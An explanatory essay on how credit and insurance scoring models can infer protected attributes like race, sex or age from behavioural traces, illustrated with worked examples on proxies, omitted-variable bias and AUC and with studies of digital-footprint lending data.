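# How predictive models infer protected attributes from behavioural data

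## What it means for a model to reconstruct a protected attribute

Companies use predictive models to estimate whether a person will repay a loan, click an advertisement or leave a job. Many of these models use records of people's behaviour, which often carry information about race, sex, age or other characteristics that the company never collected. For example, an online shop that lets customers pay after delivery might log each customer's phone, email provider and hour of purchase, and use a model to estimate the probability that the customer will not pay. (A German retailer scored customers in much this way, and economists have studied its records.) The shop doesn't ask for sex, age or ethnicity. But if older customers tend to use older email providers, and few of them shop at three in the morning, then provider and hour together give some indication of age. A model that puts weight on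 both may be sorting customers partly by age.

### Traces, proxies and redundant encodings

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or religion, that the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. The list varies by statute; the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act also covers marital status and, as LexBlog notes, income from public assistance. A behavioural trace is data that a person leaves by acting, such as the device they use, what they buy, what they click or how they word a message. It does not include facts that people state about themselves on a form. In credit scoring, the traces that someone leaves by visiting or registering on a website are called a digital footprint.

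A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected attribute. A first name on a CV is by itself a proxy for sex. Combinations are harder to spot. In *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022) imagine a company finding that 90% of people who drive a particular car model, live in a particular postcode area and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. Each feature alone may reveal little. An odd feature is not necessarily a proxy. The same paper reports that Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance when the customer's apartment number included a letter. This may well be unfair, but it involves a protected attribute only if some protected group is more likely to live at such addresses.

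Features can be proxies to different degrees, and there is no agreed threshold for when to worry. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US employment discrimination agency, describes Evolv, a company whose software predicted which employees would quit. One of the best predictors was the distance between an employee's home and workplace. Evolv dropped it because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so distance can track race. Other companies kept it. Intuitions about which features are risky can also be wrong. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of Boston mortgage applications in which ordinary credit-pricing inputs predicted race better than ZIP codes did.

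Evolv used feature exclusion, the practice of withholding a protected attribute, and sometimes its proxies, from a model. Computer scientists also call this fairness through unawareness. Its weakness is redundant encoding, which means that other features still contain information about the protected attribute after it is removed.

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, studied if-then rules that software extracts from past decisions. They showed that removing the discriminatory attributes from a dataset does not guarantee fair decisions when background knowledge links the remaining features to them. A longer version, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010), gives an illustration with made-up figures. A lender's records contain no field for race, but they show that 25% of New Yorkers are in the bad credit class,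 compared with 95% of people in the neighbourhood with ZIP code 10451. Census data show that 80% of that neighbourhood's residents are Black. Of every 100 residents, five are not in the bad class. Even if all five were Black, 75 of the 80 Black residents would be in it, or about 94%, nearly four times the city's rate. An analyst can therefore combine census data with records that never mention race to calculate the minimum share of a racial group in the bad class. The calculation does not explain why that share is so high. At least 15 of the 20 other residents are also in the bad class, and the lender may have treated everyone in the neighbourhood alike.

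The term now commonly used, "redundant encoding", appears in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. An appendix titled "Catalog of Evils" lists discrimination based on redundant encoding as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness". With online advertising in mind, Dwork and colleagues argued that when a company holds months or years of someone's activity, information about group membership may be spread across the whole history, and that deleting the fields for sex and "interested in men/women" from a Facebook profile would almost surely fail to hide that a man is gay. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst applied the concern to American employment law. They argued that discrimination by algorithm is almost always an unintentional "emergent property" of the algorithm's use, which makes its source hard to identify and hard to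 explain to a court.

How much of a protected attribute a model can infer from other features has to be measured, because a large dataset does not always reveal much about it. Cheng and colleagues set out the textbook argument that a classifier can infer race with near certainty if it has enough features that each correlate slightly with race and are independent of one another. Real features overlap, so ten measures that all reflect income give a classifier little more information about race than one does. Cheng and colleagues tested this on the health records of more than five million US patients. They added over 1,000 features, including insurance plans, allergies, vital signs and diagnoses, to a model that already had names and addresses, and learned little more about patients' race. This result comes from one setting and does not establish whether the same is true of shopping or browsing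 data.

### Measuring with AUC

Studies usually report AUC, short for "area under the curve", which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a classifier scores five customers on how likely they are to be women. The three women get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two men get 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a woman and a man, the woman scores higher in all but one, where she has 0.4 and the man has 0.6. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing yields 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking yields 1. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of clinical notes in which models distinguished Black from white patients with an AUC of up to 0.83, while more than 40 physicians could not identify patients' race from the same notes.

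AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUC and still make many wrong guesses when the group is small. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 belong to a religious minority, and the model ranks each of them above the same 95% of everyone else. The AUC is 0.95, but the remaining 5%, about 50 people, all rank above the ten members. A list of the top 60 would therefore include about 50 people who don't belong to the minority.

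The meaning of an AUC also depends on what counts as the positive case. A credit model's AUC measures how well it ranks people who default above people who pay, and doesn't measure how well its features predict sex or race. To measure proxies, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, train a separate classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features, and use that classifier's AUC as the joint strength of the proxies. The two AUCs often appear in the same discussion and are easy to confuse.

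### Four separate claims

People who say that a model "knows" a customer's sex may mean any of four things, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | Someone could predict the attribute from the model's inputs | Prediction studies, which train a classifier on people whose attribute is on record and test it on others |
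| Encoded | The model's internal state carries the attribute | Probes, small classifiers that read an attribute from a model's internal activations |
| Used | The model's output depends on the attribute | Experiments that change a cue in the input, or erase the information inside the model, and compare the outputs |
| Disparity | Groups differ in scores, decisions or errors, whatever the cause | Audits and lending records that compare outcomes by group |

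An attribute can be recoverable from a model's inputs even if the model doesn't encode it. Suppose phone brand is the only thing in the shop's data that reveals sex, and it has no bearing on who pays. Training may then give phone brand a weight of zero, which removes the information about sex at the model's first step. Anyone with records labelled by sex could still predict it from the inputs.

A larger model can encode an attribute without using it. A neural network might first compress a customer's click history into a few hundred numbers, then compute the payment score from those numbers. Age affects what people click, so a probe may be able to read age from the numbers. If the final step gives no weight to the age information, erasing it would not change any score.

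A model can use a protected attribute without producing a disparity if two effects cancel. Suppose women at the shop have shorter purchase histories, which lowers their scores by ten points on average, although they pay as reliably as men. A model that infers sex from the contents of the basket may add the ten points back. Its scores would then depend on sex, but women and men would have the same average score, so an auditor who compared only the averages would miss the dependence.

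A disparity can also arise without any use of the attribute. A lender that looks only at unpaid debts will approve a smaller share of a group that has more unpaid debts. Its scores then predict group membership slightly, so in a weak sense the attribute is both recoverable and encoded. But if unpaid debts predict default equally well within every group, the model gains nothing from this link. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020) use "proxy discrimination" only for cases where a neutral practice is useful to the firm at least partly because of its disparate impact. By that test, using commuting distance is suspect if it predicts quitting because it stands in for race, but not if long journeys wear people out whatever their race. The correlation between distance and race is the same in both cases, so measuring it cannot distinguish them.

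A model that never receives an attribute can use it only if the model encodes it, and can encode it only if it is recoverable from the inputs. Proof that such a model uses sex therefore also shows that sex is recoverable, but a prediction study, however high its AUC, shows only that sex is recoverable. A low AUC is weak evidence that the information is absent, since a better classifier or more data might find it.

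### Silent inference and deliberate masking

In the shop's case, the model would infer age without anyone noticing. Nobody asked for customers' ages, and the model has no variable named "age". It has only weights on phone, provider and hour, or, in a larger model, many unnamed weights. The developer set out to predict non-payment and, if the predictions are good, may never have a reason to look further. *Fairness Through Awareness* makes the same point about advertising, where an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if the user, the advertisers and the ad network are all unaware of it.

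Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a program that an employee of a British medical school wrote in the 1980s to reproduce human selectors' choices among applicants. To match those choices, the employee gave negative weights to being female and to being non-white. The Commission for Racial Equality concluded that the school had discriminated illegally. The investigators could point to those two weights, but a model that learned the same pattern from browsing histories would contain no explicit weights for sex or race.

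Masking differs in that someone picks a proxy on purpose. A company that wants to turn away applicants of a certain ethnicity finds that postcode tracks ethnicity, and rejects people by postcode. Its data and even its model could be identical to those of a company that stumbled on the same correlation while looking for good employees. The difference lies in what people in the company knew and wanted. Barocas and Selbst thought masking the lesser worry because employment discrimination is already hard to prove, so a prejudiced employer gains little from a complex and costly disguise, while unintended discrimination is likely to be far more common and easier to overlook. Their argument about cost has weakened since 2015, as modelling tools have become cheap, but their argument about proof still holds. Some cases fall in between, such as the companies that kept using commuting distance when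 its link to race was known, with no evident wish to exclude anyone.

US law draws a related distinction between disparate treatment, which means deciding on a protected attribute or a stand-in for it, and disparate impact, which means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group without sufficient justification. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender engages in disparate treatment if it marks down older applicants or chooses a proxy in order to do so. If a model marks them down without anyone intending it, the case has usually raised a question of disparate impact. In April 2026, however, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation under the Act, declared that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, according to its page on *12 CFR Part 1002*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports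 that two organisations have challenged the change in court.

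## Why leaving an attribute out of the data does not remove its influence

A lender accused of disparate treatment has an obvious defence if its model never received the attribute in question. Goldman Sachs used this defence in 2019, after a complaint that a man with an Apple Card had received a credit line twenty times higher than his wife's. As Gillis recounts in *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the bank replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". But the credit lines could still have depended on sex, even if sex was not an input. A short piece of algebra shows that if sex helps to predict default, and the other inputs carry information about sex, the most accurate model without sex will still use that information.

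### The averaging formula

Let Y be the outcome, which is 1 if a customer defaults and 0 if the customer pays. Let x be the traces that the model receives, and Z the protected attribute, which it does not. Developers commonly train models to keep the average squared error low. By that measure, the best prediction for a customer with traces x is E[Y|x], the average outcome among all customers with those traces. For a yes-or-no outcome this is simply their default rate. That rate equals the rate in each group, weighted by the group's share of these customers:

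E[Y|x] = Σ_z E[Y|x,z] · P(z|x)

Here E[Y|x,z] is the default rate among customers in group z with traces x, P(z|x) is the probability that a customer with traces x belongs to group z, and Σ_z means "add up over the groups". The formula holds exactly for any data.

Suppose a shop has two equally large groups of customers. In group A, 80% own phone type 1, and in group B 20% do. Everyone else owns phone type 0. Members of A default at a rate of 4% and members of B at 2%, whatever phone they own, so the phone adds no information about default once the group is known. But 80% of phone 1 owners belong to A, so the best prediction from the phone alone is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 2% = 3.6% for phone 1 and 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.4% for phone 0.

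No step in the training computes that 80%. If the shop has 10,000 customers, the 5,000 with phone 1 include 4,000 members of A, of whom 160 default, and 1,000 members of B, of whom 20 default. The software only has to count 180 defaults among 5,000 people, but that count already reflects the mix of groups. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes the inference as implicit in the definition of a price that ignores the attribute. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) derive the same formula for insurance premiums and call this implicit use of the link between x and Z "proxy discrimination".

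Some models designed to treat groups alike still infer group membership. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) considers predictors that must produce the same distribution of predictions for both groups without seeing anyone's group. The most accurate such predictor uses the probability that a person belongs to each group, given their other data, because it needs that probability to equalise the two distributions.

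In world 1, leaving out the group narrows the gap between the average predictions for A and B but does not close it. A model that received the group would predict 4% for A and 2% for B, a gap of 2 percentage points. Without the group, the average prediction is 3.36% for A and 2.64% for B, a gap of 0.72 points. But predictions for some individuals become less accurate. A member of B who owns phone 1 has a 2% risk but a score of 3.6%, and a member of A who owns phone 0 has a 4% risk but a score of 2.4%.

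### Two worlds, one model

In world 2, owners of phone 1 default at 3.6% and owners of phone 0 at 2.4%, whichever group they belong to. Perhaps phone 1 is a cheap handset that people buy when they are short of money. Each group owns the two phones in the same proportions as before.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate, group A with phone 1 | 4% | 3.6% |
| Default rate, group A with phone 0 | 4% | 2.4% |
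| Default rate, group B with phone 1 | 2% | 3.6% |
| Default rate, group B with phone 0 | 2% | 2.4% |
| Model's prediction for phone 1 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Model's prediction for phone 0 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Average prediction, A and B | 3.36% and 2.64% | 3.36% and 2.64% |
| Actual default rate, A and B | 4% and 2% | 3.36% and 2.64% |

The phone predicts default in world 1 only because it indicates the group, and in world 2 only for reasons unrelated to the group. The trained model is the same in both. A shop that holds only phone types and repayment records cannot tell which world it is in. Data on more customers would not help, because both worlds produce the same default rate for each phone. To tell the worlds apart, the shop would need to know the group of at least some customers.

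Economists know the linear version of this problem as omitted-variable bias. An online note, *omitted variable bias* (2015), uses the example of a society in which prejudice affects wages:

y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂s + e

Here y is the hourly wage, x is years of education, and s is 1 for Black workers and 0 for white workers. The term b₀ is the baseline wage, b₁ is what each year of education adds, b₂ is the difference that race makes at a given level of education, and e covers everything else. A data scientist who thinks that wages should not depend on race drops s and fits a line with education alone. The coefficient on education then becomes

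b₁* = b₁ + b₂d

where d is the slope from a regression of s on x, or roughly how much the share of Black workers changes with each extra year of education. If prejudice lowers Black workers' wages, b₂ is negative. If Black workers also have less education on average, d is negative too, and the product b₂d is positive. Education then appears to pay more than it does, and the model marks down people with little schooling partly because of race.

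The phone example follows the same rule. Group A makes up 80% of phone 1 owners and 20% of phone 0 owners, so d is 0.6. In world 1, the phone adds nothing and membership of A adds 2 points, so the phone's coefficient is 0 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points. In world 2, the phone adds 1.2 points and membership adds nothing, so the coefficient is again 1.2. It would also be 1.2 if the phone added 0.6 points and membership added 1 point.

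"Bias" here means only that, in world 1, 1.2 is the wrong estimate of what the phone contributes by itself. It is still the right number for predicting default from the phone alone, so a developer who checks only predictive accuracy will find no fault with it. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, studied this problem for variables such as ZIP codes and credit scores and proposed a way to remove the proxy effect without discarding the variables. Corrections of this kind estimate the group's effect and then average over the groups in the same way for everyone.

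### When the group adds nothing

A model gains nothing from inferring Z if Y is independent of Z given x, meaning that among people with the same traces, the outcome is equally likely in every group. E[Y|x,z] is then the same for every z, so the weights P(z|x) don't affect the result. World 2 meets this condition, but the average score is still 0.72 points higher for members of A than for members of B, because more members of A own phone 1.

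Lindholm and colleagues give a sharper example, from insurance, of the difference between being able to infer a protected attribute and using it to set a price. Each customer has two permitted features, X₁ and X₂, and a protected attribute D. Expected claims depend only on X₁, while X₂ affects how widely claims vary around that average. D has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with X₂. Together, the two features explain 82% of the variance in D, so D can largely be inferred from them. The best price equals X₁, with or without access to D, and doesn't use what X₂ reveals about D. Prices still differ slightly by D because X₁ is slightly correlated with it.

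The price therefore fails statistical parity, the requirement that prices be independent of the protected attribute. Lindholm and colleagues show that it also fails two other common tests of group fairness. They point out that enforcing parity here would be awkward, because an insurer whose customers show the 0.1 correlation would have to charge everyone the same price, while a competitor whose customers happened to show none could go on using X₁. They concede that the example is unrealistic.

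### Unintentional proxy discrimination

Prince and Schwarcz rely on the same distinction in their legal account of proxy discrimination, in which a feature is useful partly because of its disparate impact. They propose testing for it by adding the protected trait to the model and checking whether the feature still predicts the outcome.

Prince and Schwarcz give the example of a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership probably predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants. If the model included genetic risk, membership would probably no longer help predict claims, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic information. Adding race instead would probably not have this effect. The higher prices may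 fall mostly on Black customers, but in their terms that would be disparate impact without proxy discrimination on race.

Their test distinguishes the two worlds. Once the model includes the group, the phone's coefficient falls from 1.2 points to zero in world 1 and stays at 1.2 in world 2. But a firm can run the test only if it has data on the group, and a firm that practises feature exclusion may have none. Prince and Schwarcz therefore suggest that the law should allow, and perhaps require, firms to collect it. They also cite a mock court opinion by Grimmelmann and Westreich, set in the animal city of *Zootopia*, about software that screens police recruits. The judge cannot tell from the record whether the software measures fitness for police work or merely identifies each applicant's species.

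Prince and Schwarcz call unintentional proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids the use of a "directly predictive" trait, one whose predictive power the available neutral data cannot capture more directly. They describe two ways in which this can happen:

- **Causal:** The trait itself produces the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease is their clearest case. A model that may not use a genetic test could rely on visits to a support group's website.
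- **Opaque:** The trait stands in for something that nobody can readily measure. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and carefulness is hard to quantify.

They treat "indirect" proxy discrimination separately. Suppose a job requires height, but the employer has no record of applicants' heights, so the model uses Netflix viewing habits to approximate sex, which approximates height. Recording height would end the problem. More data can also help in opaque cases. As insurers collect sudden-braking data from devices in cars, they have less need to infer carefulness from sex. Real traits seldom fit only one type. For example, sex predicts life expectancy partly through hormones, partly through smoking and other habits that an insurer could record, and partly through social roles that are hard to measure.

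The averaging formula supports the claim of inevitability only if the traces carry some information about the trait, since otherwise P(z|x) is the same for everyone. Even then, the effect may be very small. If 55% of A and 45% of B owned phone 1, the average scores in world 1 would differ by only 0.02 points. Prince and Schwarcz also write that AIs "seek out" proxies, which suggests a search, but in world 1 the model arrives at the proxy by counting defaults.

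### The input fallacy

Gillis uses "input fallacy" for the belief that regulators can make an algorithm non-discriminatory by controlling its inputs. American fair lending law has traditionally focused on the inputs to a decision, and Gillis criticises three ways of applying this approach to machine learning: excluding the protected attribute, excluding its proxies as well, and limiting the model to approved inputs.

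Gillis tested exclusion by predicting two protected attributes from the other fields in mortgage application records from the Boston Federal Reserve. The AUC was 0.84 for whether an applicant was above or below the area's median age, and 0.90 for marital status. The records contain mostly traditional credit information, so Gillis regards these figures as a lower bound on what lenders with richer data could achieve. The results show that age and marital status can be predicted from the other fields, but not that a default model would use them.

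Excluding proxies requires someone to decide what counts as one. In lending, a rule against any feature that correlates strongly with race would remove much that is relevant to repayment. Banning only the features that have no value except as proxies would require knowing what causes default. Even ZIP codes, the standard example of a proxy, probably contain some relevant information. Lenders could instead be limited to a list of approved inputs, but traditional inputs can be proxies too, and such a list may shut out people without formal credit histories, who are disproportionately members of racial minorities.

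Exclusion can also widen a disparity. Gillis simulates a lender that cannot observe ability, which is equally common in every racial group and reduces default. The lender sees only whether applicants went to college. Because colleges discriminate against minority applicants in the simulation, a missing degree is less informative about a minority applicant's ability than about a white applicant's. A model that includes race can account for this, but a model without race must treat a missing degree the same way for everyone. If most borrowers are white, P(z|x) gives most of the weight to the pattern among white borrowers. In the simulation, predicted risks for white and minority borrowers were closer together when the model included race. In World 1, by contrast, including the group would widen the gap from 0.72 points to 2. Gillis accepts that inclusion is unlikely to reduce disparities when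 the attribute is directly related to the outcome, and argues that nobody can tell in advance from the inputs alone whether inclusion will widen or narrow a disparity.

Gillis would have regulators test outcomes instead, by running a lender's pricing rule on a set of hypothetical borrowers. They would check whether it treats "similarly situated" borrowers equally and whether it widens or narrows disparities compared with a baseline, such as the lender's previous method. In the phone example, this would reveal the 0.72-point gap in both worlds without explaining it. The result also depends on who counts as similarly situated. If regulators compare customers with the same phone, they will find no difference between the groups in either world, because the score depends only on the phone. Traditional statistical tests can also substantially underestimate disparities, as Jung and colleagues (2018)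 showed in *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, using records of 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City. If regulators instead compare customers with the same true risk, the pricing rule fails in world 1, because two members of B who both have a 2% risk get different scores if their phones differ. But measuring true risk requires repayment records by group, which hypothetical borrowers do not have.

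### Real differences in risk

Lenders and insurers can reply that groups differ in x because they differ in risk, and that their business is to price risk. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2025) describes the traditional standard in insurance as actuarial fairness, under which each premium equals the expected cost of the claims. Charging some customers less than that means charging others more. The reply is strongest in World 2, where owners of phone 1 default more often whichever group they belong to. Ignoring the phone there would make owners of phone 0 pay for the extra defaults.

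Prince and Schwarcz describe a real case that may be similar, the use of credit information by car and home insurers. Critics say insurers are using it as a proxy for race and income. Using credit information probably does raise premiums for poor and minority customers. But according to Prince and Schwarcz, much of the available evidence indicates that it predicts claims because it reflects how careful people are.

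But a lender in world 1 can say much the same. Group A does default more often there, and 3.6% is an accurate figure for owners of phone 1 as a whole. Predictive accuracy therefore cannot establish that a feature measures risk independently of the group. The lender would have to show that the feature still predicts default within each group. Accuracy also does not settle the legal question because, as Gillis notes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids pricing by sex whether or not sex predicts default.

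Even in world 2, the difference in x may have an unjust origin. If employers discriminate against women, women will have lower incomes, and income may predict default equally well for both sexes. Gillis calls income in such a case a "biased world" input. A model can use this input without inferring sex, but doing so carries the effects of workplace discrimination into the price of credit. Whether lenders should be free to do this is a question of fairness, which the averaging formula does not address.

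### More features and more flexible models

In world 1, a customer's group remains quite uncertain when only phone type is known. Suppose the shop also records email provider, which divides the groups 80 to 20 in the same way, is independent of phone type within each group, and is also unrelated to default. A customer with both traces typical of A then has a 94% probability of belonging to A, and the gap between the groups' average scores rises from 0.72 points to 1.06. With five such traces, it reaches 1.62. As P(z|x) approaches 0 or 1 for every customer, the gap approaches the 2 points that a model with direct access to the group would produce. Gillis expects the same convergence for attributes that are directly related to default, until a "blind" model and an "aware" one no longer differ. Real features carry more overlapping information than these do, which is why Cheng and colleagues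 learned so little about patients' race from a thousand extra features.

A model's flexibility matters because some information about a group is found only in combinations of traces. For example, half of each group might own phone 1 and half might use email provider 1. In A, everyone who owns phone 1 also uses provider 1, while in B, nobody who owns phone 1 does. Neither trace alone helps predict a person's group, but the two together identify it exactly. A linear model, which adds a fixed amount for each trace, would predict 3% for everyone in world 1. A decision tree, which can treat each combination separately, would predict 4% for A and 2% for B.

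Extra data can also weaken the influence of a missing attribute. If A defaults more often because its members have less stable incomes, and the shop begins to record income stability, then E[Y|x,z] may become nearly the same for both groups. The model could then identify almost everyone's group, but doing so would barely improve its predictions. A richer dataset can therefore strengthen or weaken the attribute's influence, depending on whether the new features mainly reveal who belongs to a group or mainly explain why the groups' outcomes differ. Economists have measured the balance between these two effects in US mortgage records.

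## Studies that predict loan default from digital footprints

The phone types in the worked example were invented, but real digital footprints help to predict default, in some cases as much as a credit bureau's score. The best-known evidence comes from *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020), which analysed records from a German online furniture retailer.

### A furniture retailer's records

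The retailer ships goods first and collects payment later, so each order is in effect a short loan. Berg and colleagues had records of 270,399 purchases between October 2015 and December 2016, averaging about €320. Customers have 14 days to pay. If they ignore three reminders, the retailer transfers the claim to a debt collection agency, on average three and a half months after the order. The economists counted this transfer as a default. For 254,808 of the purchases, the retailer also had a score from a private credit bureau, which draws on bank records and on payments to shops, phone companies and utilities. The other 15,591 came from customers with too little credit history for a score.

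The digital footprint consists of ten variables that almost any website can record at next to no cost:

- the type of device and its operating system
- the email provider, and whether the address contains the customer's name or a number
- the time of day, and the route by which the customer reached the site, such as a paid advertisement or a price comparison page
- whether the customer blocks tracking
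- whether the customer types names or addresses in lower case, or makes an error when first entering the email address

Among customers with a credit bureau score, 0.94% of purchases ended in default. Figures from an October 2018 draft show that the default rate varied widely with individual digital traces.

| Trace | Share of purchases | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 49% | 0.74% |
| iOS (iPhone or iPad) | 16% | 1.07% |
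| Android | 11% | 1.79% |
| T-Online email (part of a paid internet package) | 12% | 0.51% |
| Yahoo email | 5% | 1.96% |
| Purchase between midnight and 6am | 3% | 1.97% |
| Name or address in lower case | 8% | 2.14% |
| Error in the email address | 1% | 5.09% |

Combining two digital traces separated customers by default rate more than single traces did. Mac users with a T-Online email address defaulted on 0.36% of purchases, while Android users with a Yahoo address defaulted on 4.30%, which is higher than the 2.69% default rate among the tenth of customers with the worst credit bureau scores.

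Berg and colleagues interpreted some of these traces as signs of income, since owners of Apple devices tend to be richer, and others as signs of character, such as the self-control of people who shop at night. They had no data on customers' finances, so they could not check either interpretation. They found, however, that income cannot be the whole explanation. The most likely signs of income, which are the device, the operating system and the choice of a paid or free email provider, predicted default with an AUC of 0.610 by themselves, while the remaining traces reached 0.672.

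All ten variables together gave an AUC of 0.696, against 0.683 for the bureau score. Chance could plausibly explain a gap this small, so it is safer to call the two equally good. When the economists fitted the model on one half of the data and tested it on the other, the figures fell only slightly, to 0.688 and 0.680.

The bureau score and the footprint score were equally accurate, but they mostly picked out different people. Berg and colleagues ranked customers by each score and found a correlation between the ranks of about 10%, where 0% would mean no linear relationship and 100% a perfect one. Customers at the 90th percentile of the bureau score averaged about the 55th percentile of the footprint score, and those at the 10th percentile averaged about the 47th. Knowing a customer's bureau score therefore helps very little in predicting their footprint score. A model with both kinds of information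 reached an AUC of 0.736, well above models with only one.

The retailer's own screening may have made the correlation between the bureau score and the footprint score look lower than it is among all applicants. The retailer used both scores to estimate each customer's risk and refused deferred payment when the estimate exceeded 10%. Customers with a very poor bureau score could therefore enter the data only if their footprint was fairly good.

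### Phone records and the wording of loan requests

Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, studied 7,068 customers of a South American telecom company. The company moved them from prepaid plans to monthly bills, which gave each about $30 of credit a month, and 11% fell more than 15 days behind on their bills. Björkegren and Grissen derived about 5,500 features from records of calls and text messages made before the switch, without using their content. They chose features with a plausible link to repayment; for example, phone use that repeats monthly may indicate a salary, and erratic use may indicate trouble managing money.

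Two standard models of these features had AUCs of 0.71 and 0.76. Models of credit bureau data reached only 0.52 and 0.57, partly because many customers had thin credit files. But the advantage shrank when Björkegren and Grissen trained the phone models on customers who switched early and tested them on those who switched late. The AUCs fell to 0.63 and 0.60, still above the bureau models' 0.51 and 0.55. Some of the drop is due to shorter phone histories in this test. The rest is probably because detailed phone data can reflect events of a particular week that coincided with more or fewer defaults. Models that compared customers only with others who switched in the same week had lower AUCs in the initial test, 0.62 and 0.63, but these changed less when the models were tested on later customers, to 0.64 and 0.59.

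The wording of a loan request can also help predict default. In *When Words Sweat*, Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019) collected 122,479 loan requests posted between April 2007 and October 2008 on Prosper, an American website where individuals lend to one another. Lenders funded 19,446 of them, and 35% of those loans defaulted. Adding the text of the request to financial and demographic data improved predictions of default, and Netzer and colleagues estimate that it could raise lenders' return on investment by up to 5.75%.

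In their loan requests, borrowers who later defaulted wrote more about family, God, hardship and the near future, and pleaded more for help. Netzer and colleagues illustrate this with two invented requests for $2,000 to repair a roof. One writer mentions a long marriage and two sons, asks for help and blesses the lender. The other describes the leak and lists bills paid on time. According to their analysis, the first writer is about eight times as likely to default, all else equal. Defaulters' style also resembled that of extroverts and liars, though the researchers suspect private doubts about repayment more than deliberate deceit.

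On two European peer-to-peer lending platforms, spelling errors, text length and words about family or separation had no meaningful association with default in a model that included all of them. At the furniture retailer, however, a mistyped email address was the strongest warning sign. Typing errors may mean different things in the two settings. About a tenth of the retailer's defaults were fraud, which the footprint predicted better than default in general. But removing the fraud cases lowered the footprint's AUC only from 0.696 to 0.691, so fraud explains little of the overall result.

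### Small loans and screened customers

Wang (2019), in *Discussion of "On the Rise of FinTechs"*, doubted that results from furniture orders would carry over to long-term credit, because the average debt was only about $350 and few people would fail to pay that much for lack of money. Customers with larger orders in fact defaulted less often.

Berg and colleagues had anticipated the objection but had no data on other loans. They looked instead at 17,645 purchases by customers who later returned, and found that the footprint predicted changes in the bureau score, which lenders use for ordinary credit. When the default risk predicted from the footprint was one percentage point higher than the risk predicted from the bureau score, the bureau score later fell by about 0.28 points on a scale of 0 to 100, after adjusting for the customer's starting score. This evidence is indirect, covers only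 people who came back to the same shop, and doesn't establish whether footprints predict default on mortgages.

Screening raises a second difficulty, because a lender observes repayment only by the people it lends to. The retailer had already used the footprint to choose those people. Wang asked whether the model's predictions would hold for the customers the retailer refused, which the data cannot show. On Prosper, only about 16% of requests received funding. The telecom company was more permissive because it wanted to learn about risk, and 41% of its customers had close to the worst possible summary score at the credit bureau. But it still chose people who used their phones more than average, and studied only those who accepted the offer.

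If a lender has mostly refused members of some group, its records will contain few of their repayments. A model trained on those records is unlikely to learn that some digital traces predict default differently in that group.

### When customers learn what counts

Most of these customers had no reason to think that their email provider or calling habits would affect their credit. If they knew, some would change their behaviour, and the relationship between these behaviours and default might change too. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns observed under one policy may not hold under a new one, because people respond to it.

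Berg and colleagues reason that whether a digital footprint keeps predicting default depends on how hard it is for risky customers to imitate safe ones. If imitation takes no effort, everyone will soon look safe and the footprint will become useless. If it is hard enough that only safe customers find it worthwhile, the footprint may predict default even better than before. The variables they considered easy to change, such as a number in the email address, had an AUC of 0.609, while those they considered hard to change had an AUC of 0.673.

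This assessment estimates how difficult or expensive it would be for customers to change their digital footprints, but nobody tested it by trying to change one. Some of it looks optimistic. Typing in lower case counts as hard to change because it requires attention at every purchase, but a customer who knew the rule would only need to press the shift key. A model fitted to purchases up to February 2016 still had an AUC of 0.692 for purchases from August onwards, which suggests that customers had not learned to game it, though they may not have known that the retailer was scoring them.

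Customers sometimes find out which digital traces a company uses. Admiral, the largest car insurer in the UK, admitted in 2018 that it charged Hotmail users more, and any customer who heard the news could switch email provider. Berg and colleagues compare managing a digital footprint to wearing an expensive suit to the bank, as people once did, except that the footprint would have to be managed all day. Someone who wants a good score would buy an expensive phone, pay for email, ignore advertisements and avoid shopping at night. In an earlier draft, from July 2018, they worry that people would become afraid to express their personality online. Managing a footprint would also be harder for poorer customers, who cannot easily imitate the owner of an expensive phone, so the traces that are hardest to manipulate include some that are closely tied to wealth.

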